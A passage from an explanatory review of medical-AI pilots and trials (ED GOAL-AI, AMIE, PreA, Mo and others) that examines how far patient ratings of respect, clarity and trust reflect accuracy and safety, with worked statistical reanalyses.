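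That patient may have been right, because a device can repeat a question politely and an audio fault isn't rude. But a hospital could not, then, use the respectfulness score to find out that the software was failing.

In several early conversations, staff also saw the agent reply with phrases such as "I completely understand" when seriously ill patients became tearful. Palliative care clinicians learn to say something like "I can only imagine" instead, because "I completely understand" claims an experience they haven't had. The agent made this mistake even though its training was meant to teach it how to respond to distress.

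At most three of the 55 patients withheld the top rating for respect, so if more than three heard the phrase while crying, at least one of them gave the top rating anyway. The phrase may bother trainers more than patients, or patients may have forgiven it because the rest of the conversation was kind. They may also have disliked it but not wanted to say so with a researcher at the bedside. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the crying patients about that moment.

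Rahman and colleagues list four limitations: the well-resourced hospital, the device's limited computing power, the need for training on more real conversations, and the need to involve patients and clinicians in the design. They don't discuss whether the researcher's presence could have raised the ratings.

### How much a run without failures proves

The team traced the four technical failures to how the software managed its cache, the short-term store that lets a language model keep track of earlier turns in a conversation. All four occurred in the first 23 conversations, and none occurred after the repair. If the team made the repair directly after the 23rd conversation, 32 conversations followed it without a technical failure.

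The repair probably helped. If it had made no difference and the four failures had occurred at random among the 55 conversations, the chance of all four occurring in the first 23 would have been about 2.6%. This figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the failures determined when the team stopped to make the repair.

It is harder to say how reliable the repaired version is. As with PatientGPT's pilot of 400 conversations, a run of *n* conversations without a failure sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. At the usual 95% level, the limit is:

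highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 32, the upper limit is 8.9%, so 32 conversations without a technical failure are compatible with a failure rate of about one in 11. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, which gives 3% for 100 conversations without a failure and 0.3% for 1,000. To show that a serious failure happens less than once in 1,000 conversations, a team would need about 3,000 conversations without one.

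Similar reasoning applies to a single failure. One invented diagnosis in 55 conversations is a rate of 1.8%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% (one in 2,000) to 9.7% (nearly one in ten). A hospital would make very different decisions at those two rates. Fixing the cache may have removed the cause of this error, but language models also invent statements when the cache is working properly.

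These calculations cover only failures that someone noticed. A researcher at the bedside would notice a repeated question immediately but could easily miss an omission like the one in Mrs Marsh's conversation. The calculations also assume that later patients resemble earlier ones. A hospital that offered the tool to patients who were more confused or spoke less English could see failures that did not occur among these 55.

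Rahman and colleagues report the ratings for all 55 patients together. Comparing the first 23 with the last 32 would have helped test whether patients' ratings respond to technical quality, because the repair between the two groups mainly changed how often the agent broke down. Higher ratings after the repair would have been some evidence that they do. Unchanged ratings would have cast doubt on it, although a comparison of such small groups could detect only a large change.

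### When "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Patients also rated how much they felt heard and understood by the agent and by their doctors. The doctors averaged 4.49 out of 5 and the agent 4.25. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .129), and the paper's abstract describes the ratings as comparable.

A *p*-value of .129 means that a gap at least this large would arise about 13% of the time if there were no real difference. It doesn't mean that there is no real difference. A confidence interval for the gap is more useful, and the published figures allow a reconstruction. If the team used a paired *t* test on all 55 patients, a *p*-value of .129 corresponds to a *t* value of about 1.54, and the rest follows:

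difference = 4.49 − 4.25 = 0.24

standard error = 0.24 / 1.54 ≈ 0.156

95% interval = 0.24 ± 2.00 × 0.156 ≈ −0.07 to 0.55

The data are thus consistent with anything from a very slight advantage for the agent to an advantage of more than half a point for the doctors. Half a point is large on this scale, equivalent to half the patients rating the doctors one point higher than the agent and the other half rating them the same.

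To show equivalence, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. If they chose a margin of 0.3 of a point, this study could not show equivalence, because the interval extends to 0.55. If the agent and the doctors really were equal, a study with the same spread of answers would need about 130 patients to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

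The comparison has other weaknesses. Patients rated the agent straight after a conversation entirely about what mattered to them, but when rating their doctors they were presumably thinking of contacts that also dealt with tests, medicines and delays. The paper calls the doctors "primary doctors", which could mean family doctors or the doctors in charge in the emergency department. Emergency doctors may have had only a few minutes with the patient. A fairer comparison would have a clinician ask the same five questions in the same amount of time.

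The question comes from a 2016 version of the Feeling Heard and Understood measure for hospital patients receiving palliative care. No patient reported feeling "not at all" heard by the agent.

### The nurse-led conversations that came first

ED GOAL-AI is an automated version of ED GOAL, which is conducted by people. Veeva's *Advance Care Planning in the Emergency Department*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes ED GOAL as a six-minute motivational interview. The interview encourages seriously ill older adults to discuss their future care with the clinicians who treat them outside the hospital. In the version the researchers later tested in a trial, nurses spoke to patients through a tablet held by a research staff member.

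Rahman and colleagues modelled their four survey questions on feasibility studies of the human-led conversations from 2019 and 2021. Keeping the same topics is sensible because it should eventually allow a comparison between human and AI. But a small team developed these questions to find out whether patients in an emergency department would tolerate a new kind of conversation. High scores show that patients tolerated it and perhaps liked it. They don't show whether the conversation later changed anything. For the nurses' version, there is a randomized trial on that question.

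Ouchi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, randomized 141 seriously ill but stable patients to the nurse-led conversation or to a control group. The conversation made no significant difference to the main outcome, patients' own reports of how engaged they were in planning their care. But after three months clinicians had recorded a conversation about the patient's goals for 24% of the nurse-led group, compared with 10% of the control group, and after six months for 31% compared with 13%.

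The six-month difference of about 19 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 32 points, so it is fairly clear that there was a benefit, but its size is uncertain. As with the heard-and-understood scores, the non-significant result for patient-reported engagement in a trial of this size does not prove that the conversation had no effect on how patients saw their own planning.

Still, the two outcomes disagreed, and researchers relying on patients' answers alone would have called the trial a failure. The questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect a real change, or the nurse's call may have led clinicians to write down conversations that made little impression on the patients. Ouchi and colleagues conclude that emergency department visits may be a good opportunity to encourage these conversations.

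The ED GOAL-AI pilot ended with the bedside survey, so it cannot show whether a doctor later read the patient's answers or acted on them. This is the most important gap in the study, because the tool is meant to tell doctors what patients want.

*Effect of Emergency Department Initiated Video Enhanced Advance Care Planning* (2026), a more recent trial led by Angelo Volandes in three emergency departments, followed patients for longer. Patients in the intervention group watched a video about planning their care and then talked about it, which triggered an entry in the electronic record. Assessors who did not know each patient's group checked documentation and, for patients who died, whether their care had matched their goals. According to Mass General Brigham's *Emergency Department Intervention Boosts Advance Care Planning and Goal-Aligned, End-of-Life Care*, the programme improved both.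 A trial of an AI version could measure the same outcomes, though these results are not evidence that it would improve them.

### AMIE in an urgent care clinic

The patients who used AMIE were in a calmer situation because they did not need emergency care and typed from home. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded pregnant patients and people who booked for a mental health problem.

The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 patients agreed by phone to take part. Twenty of them never completed the consent form and six didn't turn up, so 114 started. Many of the other patients were ineligible, so they can't all be counted as refusals, but the ratings still come from a small and rather willing group. Recruitment was so slow that the team raised the payment for a session from $25 to $50.

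The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. More than half of all urgent visits were by people over 60, while 51% of the participants were under 50. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer so that a physician could watch each conversation by screen-sharing. The supervising physicians reported that some people needed help with passwords, microphones and screen-sharing before they could start. Older patients took longer because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. People who would have found AMIE hard to use were therefore less likely to take part and rate it.

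Of the 98 patients in the analysis, 89 completed the survey after the conversation. The nine missing responses could not have changed the results much. If 80% of the 89 answered favourably and all nine missing patients would have answered unfavourably, the favourable share would drop to 73%.

The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, so the true rate of stops could plausibly be as high as about 3%. According to the study's preprint, physicians did speak up three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming.

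*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's post on Google's blog, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a higher count for this version than the preprint gave, with physicians correcting or adding to as many as six conversations and noting one made-up statement. The journal version may include remarks that the preprint left out, or use a broader definition. Six in about 100 would be compatible with a true rate of 2% to 13%.

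Either count is more informative than the number of stops. An unsupervised version would have no physician to explain when to go to an emergency department, and a patient who never heard the explanation wouldn't know to rate AMIE lower for omitting it. In this study, the physician had already given patients any missing explanation in the debrief before the survey.

### Why patients gave lower ratings than doctors

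Patients mostly rated AMIE favourably, particularly for politeness, listening and putting them at ease. Most would be happy to use it again. The clinical evaluators rated it even higher, giving the top mark for addressing the patient's concerns in all 98 conversations, for maintaining the patient's welfare in 96 and for empathy in 92.

Some of this gap may be due to how the scores were calculated. Three evaluators rated each conversation, and the published score is the median of their marks, so one lower mark has no effect when the other two evaluators give the top mark. If each evaluator independently had an 80% chance of giving the top mark, the median would be the top mark in about 90% of conversations (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Each patient rating comes from one person, so a lower mark always counts.

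The two groups also judged different things. Evaluators read the conversation afterwards, while patients had logged in, waited for replies and typed their answers while worried about their health. Brodeur and colleagues note that doctors and patients often disagree about the quality of ordinary consultations too. Neither group's ratings are the correct ones, but a hospital that wants to know how patients experienced AMIE needs the patients' own ratings.

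Real patients also gave lower ratings than the actors who had played patients in Google's earlier tests, most clearly on trust. Fewer than half of the real patients agreed that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Less than 10% disagreed, so most of the rest were neutral or felt unable to judge. Actors have little reason to worry about confidentiality, because their medical histories are invented.

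These were among the least favourable answers in either pilot, and they came from questions that weren't in the ED GOAL-AI survey. Its four questions covered how the conversation went but not what would happen to the patient's words afterwards. The gap between 95% for respect in one study and less than half for trust in the other is therefore weak evidence of which system patients would prefer. Fraga (2026) put the problem of trust in the headline of *Google testa chatbot médico em pacientes reais*, a Brazilian article about the *Lancet* version.

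### What patients said in interviews

Twenty of the 100 patients also gave interviews, for which they were paid extra. Many had been sceptical at first but came to like AMIE. They described it as empathetic and human-like, praised its plain language and said it made them feel understood. Some found it less intimidating than a clinician. They also liked being able to organize their thoughts before a short appointment, and they preferred its detailed questions to the standard forms clinics send out.

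In interviews, patients worried about privacy and wanted to know how the system passed their information to the doctor, which fits the many neutral survey answers about confidentiality. They also doubted that AMIE could handle complex or high-risk problems, and thought it was suitable for primary care questions but not for emergencies. Their favourable ratings therefore do not show that they would support using it in an emergency department.

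The interviews have their own biases. The volunteers were mostly women (80%), and a member of the study team asked the questions. So many people dropped out before their interviews that the team began interviewing patients right after their conversation with AMIE. These patients could say whether they felt prepared, but they didn't yet know whether the doctor would use what they had typed.

Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the AMIE transcript or summary beforehand. They found AMIE helpful for preparation in 33 of the remaining 44, which is 75% of the visits for which a doctor had read the material and answered the survey, but only 34% of all 98. A patient who had carefully explained a problem to AMIE might have had to start again with a doctor who had not read the conversation. Ratings collected before the appointment cannot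 capture any disappointment this caused.

The team also interviewed the ten doctors who had seen the most study patients. They said that they built rapport faster and that patients arrived better organized, which left more time for discussion. The claim in the title of Schaekermann's announcement, that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians, is probably based partly on these interviews. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but the doctors knew which patients had used AMIE and were comparing them from memory with patients who had not volunteered for a study.

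### What a study without a comparison group can show

A single-arm pilot is a good way to find faults. Bedside use exposed the cache problem in ED GOAL-AI, and real conversations revealed that AMIE became too slow. A pilot can also show whether patients can finish a conversation and how long it takes.

Bad ratings from a pilot would be more convincing than good ones. The patients were volunteers, staff were on hand to help, and everyone knew that researchers were watching. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that being watched may have inflated the ratings. If most patients had still called the agent disrespectful, a hospital would have had good reason to abandon it. Favourable ratings show only that the agent did well under conditions that made good ratings likely.

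The ratings also don't show how much of the credit belongs to the AI, because there was no comparison group. If a researcher had sat with the same 55 patients and asked the five questions from a printed sheet, perhaps 90% would also have called that "completely respectful" because somebody had finally asked what mattered to them. If only 60% had done so, the agent's 95% would be impressive.

The nurse-led version of ED GOAL would make an unusually good comparison. Its nurses also spoke to patients through a tablet held by research staff, so a trial could keep the device, setting and staff presence the same and vary only whether a nurse or the AI was speaking. The trial would have to be much larger than the pilot. If 84% of patients gave a favourable answer in one group and 74% in the other, researchers would need about 260 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.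 Providing an estimate like the 84% for this calculation is one of the most useful things a pilot can do.

Rahman and colleagues also don't report how many patients declined to take part. If 45 had declined, only 46 of the 100 patients offered the conversation would have taken part and found it acceptable. Some of the 45 might have declined because they were in pain or didn't want to join a study, rather than because they objected to AI. A researcher could find out by recording each refusal and asking for the reason, which takes less than a minute and requires no comparison group.

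## Controlled trials that use patient ratings as an outcome

In a controlled trial, some patients use the AI and others get something else, such as a nurse, a simpler chatbot or an ordinary appointment. Researchers usually assign patients to these groups, called arms, at random. The arms should then be similar in age, health and eagerness to please, so a difference in ratings that is too large to be due to chance must come from something that happened after the assignment.

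### What a comparison removes

It helps to think of a patient's rating as a sum:

rating = true experience + shared bias + arm-specific bias

A shared bias affects both arms equally. Mrs Marsh may add half a point out of politeness whether she is rating a tablet or a nurse. An arm-specific bias affects only one arm. She might give the tablet extra credit because it is new, or mark it down because she dislikes talking to machines. When researchers subtract one arm's average from the other's, they are left with:

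difference in ratings = difference in true experience + difference in arm-specific bias

Comparing the two arms removes the effect of politeness on ratings, but not the effect of novelty, which raises only the chatbot's. If patients rate a chatbot 4.5 and a nurse 4.2, and novelty added 0.3 to the chatbot's rating, the two experiences were equally good. A larger trial would only measure the same misleading difference more precisely. The best remedy is blinding, or keeping patients from knowing which arm they are in, but patients can usually tell a chatbot from a nurse.

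A bias that affects both arms of a trial can still shrink the difference between them when ratings are near the top of the scale. Suppose four patients in the control arm would honestly answer 3, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, and four in the AI arm would answer 4, 4, 5 and 5. The averages differ by one point. Now suppose politeness adds a point to every answer, up to the maximum of 5. The control patients give 4, 4, 5 and 5, and all four patients in the AI arm give 5, so the difference falls to half a point. A small difference between two very high averages may therefore understate the difference in patients' experience.

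### Google's visit-preparation trial

Tan and colleagues largely avoided the novelty problem by giving both arms a chatbot. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked the same on the patient's phone. The control chatbot had short instructions to answer health questions, avoid giving medical advice and keep a running summary for the visit. The visit-preparation agent had much longer instructions that set out its steps in order. Patients could not see these instructions, so enthusiasm for AI, or distrust of it, should have affected both arms about equally. Because both arms used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether preparing with one is better than preparing without one.

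The team randomized 5,960 American adults, a fifth of them to the control chatbot and the rest to a standard or a concise version of the agent. Only 1,656 started using the one they were assigned. After exclusions, 802 people remained. They had 866 conversations, 725 with the agent and 141 with the control chatbot. Patients answered a survey after 460 of these conversations. Three primary care doctors, who did not know the study's design, reviewed 272 completed conversations. The table combines the two versions of the agent, as the main analysis did, and gives the share of ratings that were 4 or 5 out of 5.

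| Outcome | Agent | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Patient felt confident of making the most of the visit | 81.4% | 69.6% |
| Patient was satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Patient would probably use it again | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| Doctor rated every step safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |
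| Doctor rated every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Doctor found the topics and summary suited to the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% |

All the differences except the one for safety were statistically significant. The gap of 16.8 percentage points in feeling prepared has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 29 points, so the agent probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The survey had no questions about respect or the clarity of the explanations.

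The safety ratings were similar, but the interval for the difference ranged from about 8 points worse for the agent to 3 points better. The doctors found five conversations that were comprehensive and well suited to the patient but fell short on safety or appropriateness. All five came from the concise version, which accounted for only 97 of the 272 reviewed conversations. Five cases are too few to show that the shorter replies were the cause, but a developer should examine them before choosing that version.

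Exclusions after random assignment weaken the comparison somewhat. The team dropped conversations that were empty or not about health, that began elsewhere in the app, or that came from ineligible people. This left 46% of the agent's conversations and 37% of the control chatbot's, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The chatbots may have contributed to this gap, since someone who gets an unhelpful first reply may give up before mentioning a health problem. The remaining groups also differed in the appointments they were preparing for, with specialist visits making up 35% of the agent's conversations and 23% of the control chatbot's.

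After Tan and colleagues adjusted for the type of visit, age, sex, disease area and the topics covered, the agent still did significantly better on feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and satisfaction, but its advantages in making the most of the visit and in willingness to reuse it were no longer significant.

In a follow-up survey two weeks later, patients reported whether they had raised the topics they had prepared, which is a more useful outcome. Of those who had seen a doctor by then, 33 of 46 (72%) in the agent arm and 9 of 13 (69%) in the control arm said they had. These numbers are too small to show whether feeling better prepared changed what patients did at the appointment.

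### What the missing answers could hide

Patients rated only 381 of the 725 conversations with the agent, and about 281 of those ratings were positive on feeling prepared. If all 725 had been rated, the share of positive ratings could have been anywhere from 39% (281 of 725), if the 344 missing ratings were all negative, to 86% (625 of 725), if they were all positive. For the control chatbot, which received 79 ratings from 141 conversations, the limits are 32% and 76%. Without some assumption about the people who didn't answer, we cannot tell from the trial which chatbot left more people feeling prepared.

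These limits need no assumptions, but they describe extremes. A more realistic check is to work out how different the non-responders would have to be from the responders to cancel the result. Assuming the control chatbot's non-responders felt as prepared as its responders, the agent's lead would disappear only if no more than about 38% of the agent's non-responders felt prepared, compared with 73.8% of its responders. People who gave up in frustration may well have skipped the survey, but this would have to be much more common in the agent arm to cancel the lead. There is no sign that it was, since the arms had similar response rates (53% for the agent and 56% for the control) and similar shares of conversations that ended early. The agent's lead is therefore more trustworthy than the 73.8% figure itself.

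### Why patients' and doctors' ratings did not correlate

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations, and conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rank the conversations in the same order, and 0 means that one ranking does not help predict the other.

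The finding is weaker than it sounds. Researchers normally call a correlation significant when the data rule out zero, but Tan and colleagues tested whether each correlation exceeded 0.3, the level they had chosen in advance as moderate. If the true correlation were 0.2, adding more patients would not make it significant by that test.

According to the appendix, this analysis covered conversations with both kinds of rating, but the text does not give their number. If the reviewed conversations had the same survey response rates as the rest, there were about 146. If only people who finished their conversation answered the survey, there were about 250. Either way, an observed correlation would have to be roughly 0.4 or more to be significantly above 0.3, even before the correction for testing dozens of pairs. An observed correlation of 0.2 in 146 conversations would have a 95% interval of about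 0.04 to 0.35, so it would be distinguishable from zero but still count as "not significant" in this analysis.

Noise in the ratings also makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Reliability can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between conversations. The attenuation formula shows its effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of patients' ratings × reliability of doctors' ratings)

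If the true correlation is 0.5 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25. A substantial relationship would then fall below the 0.3 threshold. The actual reliabilities are unknown. Each patient answered each question once, and only one doctor reviewed each conversation, so the trial could not measure how well doctors agreed.

Scores near the ceiling reduce the correlation further. Suppose a doctor calls 94 of 100 conversations safe and patients are satisfied with 74. Even if patients detect danger perfectly, so that all six unsafe conversations are among the 26 that left them dissatisfied, the correlation between "safe" and "satisfied" is only 0.43, because so few conversations were unsafe and 20 patients were dissatisfied for other reasons. In the trial, doctors gave every summary 5 out of 5 for safety, so the team could not calculate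 a correlation for that rating.

In the trial, one patient's answer was a poor guide to one doctor's rating of the same conversation. Nearly all the observed correlations lay between −0.3 and 0.3, and even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The cause could be noise or a real difference in judgement, so the trial doesn't show that patients and doctors respond to unrelated things. In either case, the survey gives a hospital little help in finding its bad conversations.

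Patients and doctors agreed on average. Patients felt better prepared by the agent, and doctors found it more comprehensive. Averages are also less noisy than single ratings, so patient ratings may be more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for judging individual conversations, although one comparison is not much evidence.

### When patients know which arm they are in

Trials in hospitals more often compare AI with no AI. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that patients used on a phone before seeing a specialist. In about three and a half minutes, it took a history and wrote a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial ran at two busy hospitals in western China with 111 specialists. The analysis included 2,069 people, about a fifth of them relatives or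 other carers. A third used PreA alone, a third used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it. For this last group, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

People who used PreA alone rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among those who did not use it. They also gave higher ratings for the doctor's attentiveness (3.87 against 3.36) and for interpersonal regard (4.02 against 3.43), the measure closest to respectfulness. The control averages were well below 5, so a ceiling effect is much less of a concern here than in the ED GOAL-AI pilot.

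The paper also reports the gain in ease of communication as 16%, but this percentage depends on how the researchers number the five possible answers. Numbering them from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5 would turn the same responses into a gain of 23%, although the difference would still be 0.55 points.

The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out that these ratings concern the specialist visit that followed, not the chatbot. The trial suggests that PreA improved patients' experience of their doctors, which may matter more to them than their experience of the chatbot, but the ratings do not show whether PreA was respectful or clear.

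A real improvement is plausible, because a doctor who has read the history can spend less time collecting facts and more time responding to the patient. Consultations were shorter with PreA, averaging 3.1 minutes compared with 4.4. But patients knew whether they had received the new service, and those who had may have felt better looked after and rated the doctor more generously. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is less worrying because objective results, such as the consultation times, pointed in the same direction as the ratings. The shorter visits are good evidence that PreA changed the consultations, but they can't show how much of the half-point gain came from that change and how much from patients' pleasure at getting something extra.

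A chatbot could also affect a consultation by changing what the patient knows rather than what the doctor does. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan that randomized patients' access to a chatbot when they booked an appointment. The paper suggests that such a tool may shift the balance of authority between doctor and patient by narrowing the gap in information between them. A patient who arrives with some knowledge may find the same explanation clearer, or may notice sooner that the doctor has skipped something.

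Staff help made no significant difference to patients' ratings in the PreA trial. This slightly eases the concern that the researcher at the bedside influenced ratings in the ED GOAL-AI pilot. But PreA's users rated a doctor they saw later, when the helper's presence probably mattered less. A stricter trial would also give the control arm three and a half minutes with a phone, perhaps with a chatbot that explains how the hospital works. Both arms would then get something new, and they would differ mainly in the history and the report.

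### An early trial at a reception desk

An older trial had a similar problem, because patients knew who or what was answering and their satisfaction was the main outcome, but it added judges who did not know which arm they were rating. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan et al., 2024) tested a chatbot at a hospital reception desk in Shenzhen. Patients asked it aloud where to go, which department they needed or how to take a medicine, and a nurse stepped in when an alert flagged a doubtful answer. In the control arm, patients spoke to a nurse face to face. Satisfaction averaged 3.91 out of 5 among 1,080 patients in the chatbot arm and 3.39 among 1,084 in the nurse arm.

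A panel of clinical experts and laypeople rated the recorded answers without knowing which arm they came from. The panel gave the chatbot arm 4.14 for empathy and the nurses 3.27. Scores for clarity were much closer, at 3.86 and 3.71, and scores for factual accuracy and safety hardly differed.

The researchers removed giveaways such as "I'm a language model", but the chatbot's style probably remained recognizable. In an example from the team's earlier laboratory comparison, a patient asked where the gastroenterology department was. The nurse's reply, "Area B on the first floor", scored 2 for empathy. The chatbot gave the same location, wished the patient a nice day, offered further help and scored 4. A rater who sees a few hundred such answers can easily guess which ones came from the chatbot. The example also suggests that pleasantries raise empathy scores considerably, though a patient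 hurrying to an appointment may prefer the nurse's shorter reply.

The patient questionnaire asked whether patients had felt treated with friendliness and respect, and they could answer "yes", "neutral" or "no". The results table in the trial's supplement reports patients' satisfaction but not their answers to this question, and the panel's empathy score cannot replace those answers.

Two other results depend less on patients' willingness to criticize. Patients had to repeat a question in 3.2% of conversations in the chatbot arm and 14.4% in the nurse arm, and they expressed negative emotion in 2.4% and 7.8%, respectively. Both results fit the higher satisfaction scores in the chatbot arm. Fuller answers are a likely reason, but some patients may also not bother to argue with a machine.

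The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* raises a statistical objection. Twenty nurses worked in the trial, rotating between the arms every four hours, and the analysis apparently treated every patient as independent. But patients who meet the same brusque nurse tend to give similarly low scores, so a thousand patients carry less information than they seem to. The usual correction is:

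effective number of patients = actual number / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC)

Here *m* is the number of patients per nurse, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike the scores of patients with the same nurse are. With about 54 patients per nurse and an ICC of 0.05, a plausible but invented value, 1,084 patients provide as much information as about 300 independent patients. If the same correction applied to both arms, the half-point difference in satisfaction would remain clearly significant, but the small difference in ease of understanding would not. This estimate is pessimistic because differences between nurses partly cancel out when the same nurses work in both arms. Still, the trial provides much stronger evidence for higher satisfaction than for clearer answers.

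The alert system missed six of 40 answers that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. An example in the supplement shows that an unsafe answer can be courteous. When a parent reported that a child was suddenly struggling to breathe, the chatbot expressed sympathy and directed them to the children's department on the third floor, and mentioned the emergency department only afterwards. Reviewers gave that answer the lowest safety score.

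### Trials that asked patients about clarity

In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024) asked patients whether the information was clear. They studied Mo, an assistant that the French health insurer Alan added to its medical chat service. When a patient wrote in, Mo, clearly labelled as an AI, restated the problem and offered to help. The patient could accept or wait for a doctor. A doctor reviewed each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and joined the chat at the end to confirm or add to the advice.

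Over three weeks in autumn 2024, the service randomly offered Mo in 474 of 926 eligible conversations. Of the patients offered it, 81 declined and 53 did not respond in time. Lizée and colleagues say they compared conversations where the service offered Mo with those where it did not. This comparison preserves the benefit of randomization, because patients who refuse Mo may differ from those who accept it. It also dilutes any effect, since more than a quarter of the patients offered Mo never used it.

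Patients rated clarity at 3.73 out of 4 when the service offered Mo and 3.62 when it did not, a significant difference. This is equivalent to 11 patients in 100 answering "perfectly" clear instead of "substantially" clear. Ratings of trust (3.63 with the offer and 3.65 without) and of feeling heard and understood (3.72 and 3.70) were almost the same. If patients had just been pleased by the quick replies, one would expect every score to rise. But patients were also rating the doctor's closing message, so the clarity score reflects both Mo and the doctor.

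The trial's weak point is that only 17% of patients in the Mo arm gave ratings, compared with 24% in the control arm (roughly 81 and 108 people). This difference is too large to put down to chance, so offering Mo probably changed who responded. Random assignment made the patients in the two arms alike, but those who gave ratings may still differ if the AI affected the decision to respond.

The result is fragile, because slightly lower ratings from some of the patients who didn't respond could have erased the Mo arm's advantage. If 24% of the Mo arm had responded, there would have been about 33 more ratings. If those ratings had averaged 3.35, between "substantially" and "perfectly" clear, the Mo arm's average would have dropped to 3.62 and its advantage would have vanished. Lizée and colleagues found no significant differences in age or sex between respondents and non-respondents, but people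 of the same age and sex can have very different opinions of a chatbot.

Doctors on the service rated 95% of the 298 completed Mo conversations good or excellent and found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. They knew that Mo had written the messages, and nobody rated the doctors' own conversations in the same way. The trial can therefore compare the arms on patients' ratings but not on safety. Its patients were also far from typical of an emergency department. Their average age was 32, and Mo handed over anyone who showed signs of mental distress.

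A smaller trial found similar clarity ratings but a difference in reassurance. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* randomized 86 patients due to have a CT scan. Half received their information from a chatbot that looks up reference material before it answers, and half from a doctor. Clarity ratings averaged 8.64 out of 10 for the chatbot and 8.86 for the doctor. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 points in the doctor's favour to 0.4 in the chatbot's, so a large gap is unlikely.

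The doctor scored much higher than the chatbot for easing patients' concerns (8.30 compared with 6.46). If patients had rated only clarity, the chatbot would have seemed an adequate replacement. Patients may understand the risks of a scan and still want a person to reassure them. This difference matters for someone like Mrs Marsh, whose main worry is not about the scan. However, the chatbot shortened doctors' later consultations to a median of two minutes, compared with more than three in the other arm, so a hospital could use it to explain the procedure and leave the doctor free to deal with patients' fears.

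### When patients choose for themselves

Without random assignment, even a large difference in ratings is hard to interpret. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Conversational Agents to Improve Patient Experience*, surveyed 394 members of a Chinese online panel who had recently visited a hospital outpatient department. Of these, 209 reported using a chatbot during the visit and 185 reported not using one. As in the PreA trial, respondents rated the doctor. Chatbot users gave higher ratings for courtesy and respect (4.20 against 3.84 out of 5) and clear explanation (4.13 against 3.91).

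These patients were not assigned to use a chatbot, and users already differed from non-users. Among users, 28% described their health as very good and 17% as fair, compared with 14% and 41% of non-users. The groups also differed in sex, income, education and the seniority of the doctor they saw. Healthier people tend to have simpler appointments and may be in a better mood when they answer a survey.

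Li and colleagues used regression to estimate the difference between users and non-users who were alike in the characteristics the survey measured. The gap in the overall score fell from 0.39 to 0.30 points and remained significant. In the same analysis, being in very good rather than fair health was associated with a score 0.52 points higher, a considerably larger difference than the one for chatbot use.

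The remaining 0.30 could be an effect of the chatbot, or of things the survey didn't measure, such as confidence with technology or the quality of the hospital. A hospital that can afford a good chatbot may also have shorter queues and less hurried doctors. Li and colleagues conclude that chatbots could improve patients' experience and recommend that public hospitals deploy them, which is more than this design can support.

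Chatbot users gave higher ratings on all 19 questions, including how well the doctor protected their privacy. A chatbot that collects symptoms beforehand might improve a doctor's explanations, but how it would improve privacy is less obvious. The pattern suggests that the ratings were higher partly because users felt more positive about the whole visit.

Li and colleagues could have tested this with the original questionnaire's sections on the hospital's physical surroundings and fees, but they left those out because they were interested in the doctors. A chatbot is unlikely to improve the surroundings or lower the fees. If its users had rated those higher too, much of the apparent gain in respect and clarity would probably have had nothing to do with the chatbot.

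## Whether patient ratings follow accuracy, safety and technical quality

High patient ratings for a chatbot are a sign that its advice is correct only if patients give lower ratings when the advice is wrong. To test this, researchers need an independent judgement of the same care, such as a review of medical records. Most studies that compare ratings with such a judgement are about doctors and hospitals, and researchers disagree about what these studies show.

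### Recommended care

*Patients' global ratings of their health care* (2006), a study led by John Chang, covered 236 Americans aged 65 or over who were at risk of declining health. It used 207 measures to check whether they had received the recommended care for 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease and malnutrition, over 13 months. Patients then rated their care 9 out of 10 on average, according to RAND (2006), one of the organizations behind the study, but they had received recommended care only 55% of the time.

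Those two figures don't show whether ratings follow the quality of care, because patients could be generous on average and still rate better care higher. More importantly, Chang and colleagues found no significant association between patients' overall ratings and the technical quality of their care, meaning how much of the recommended care they got. Patients whose doctors communicated well did give higher ratings.

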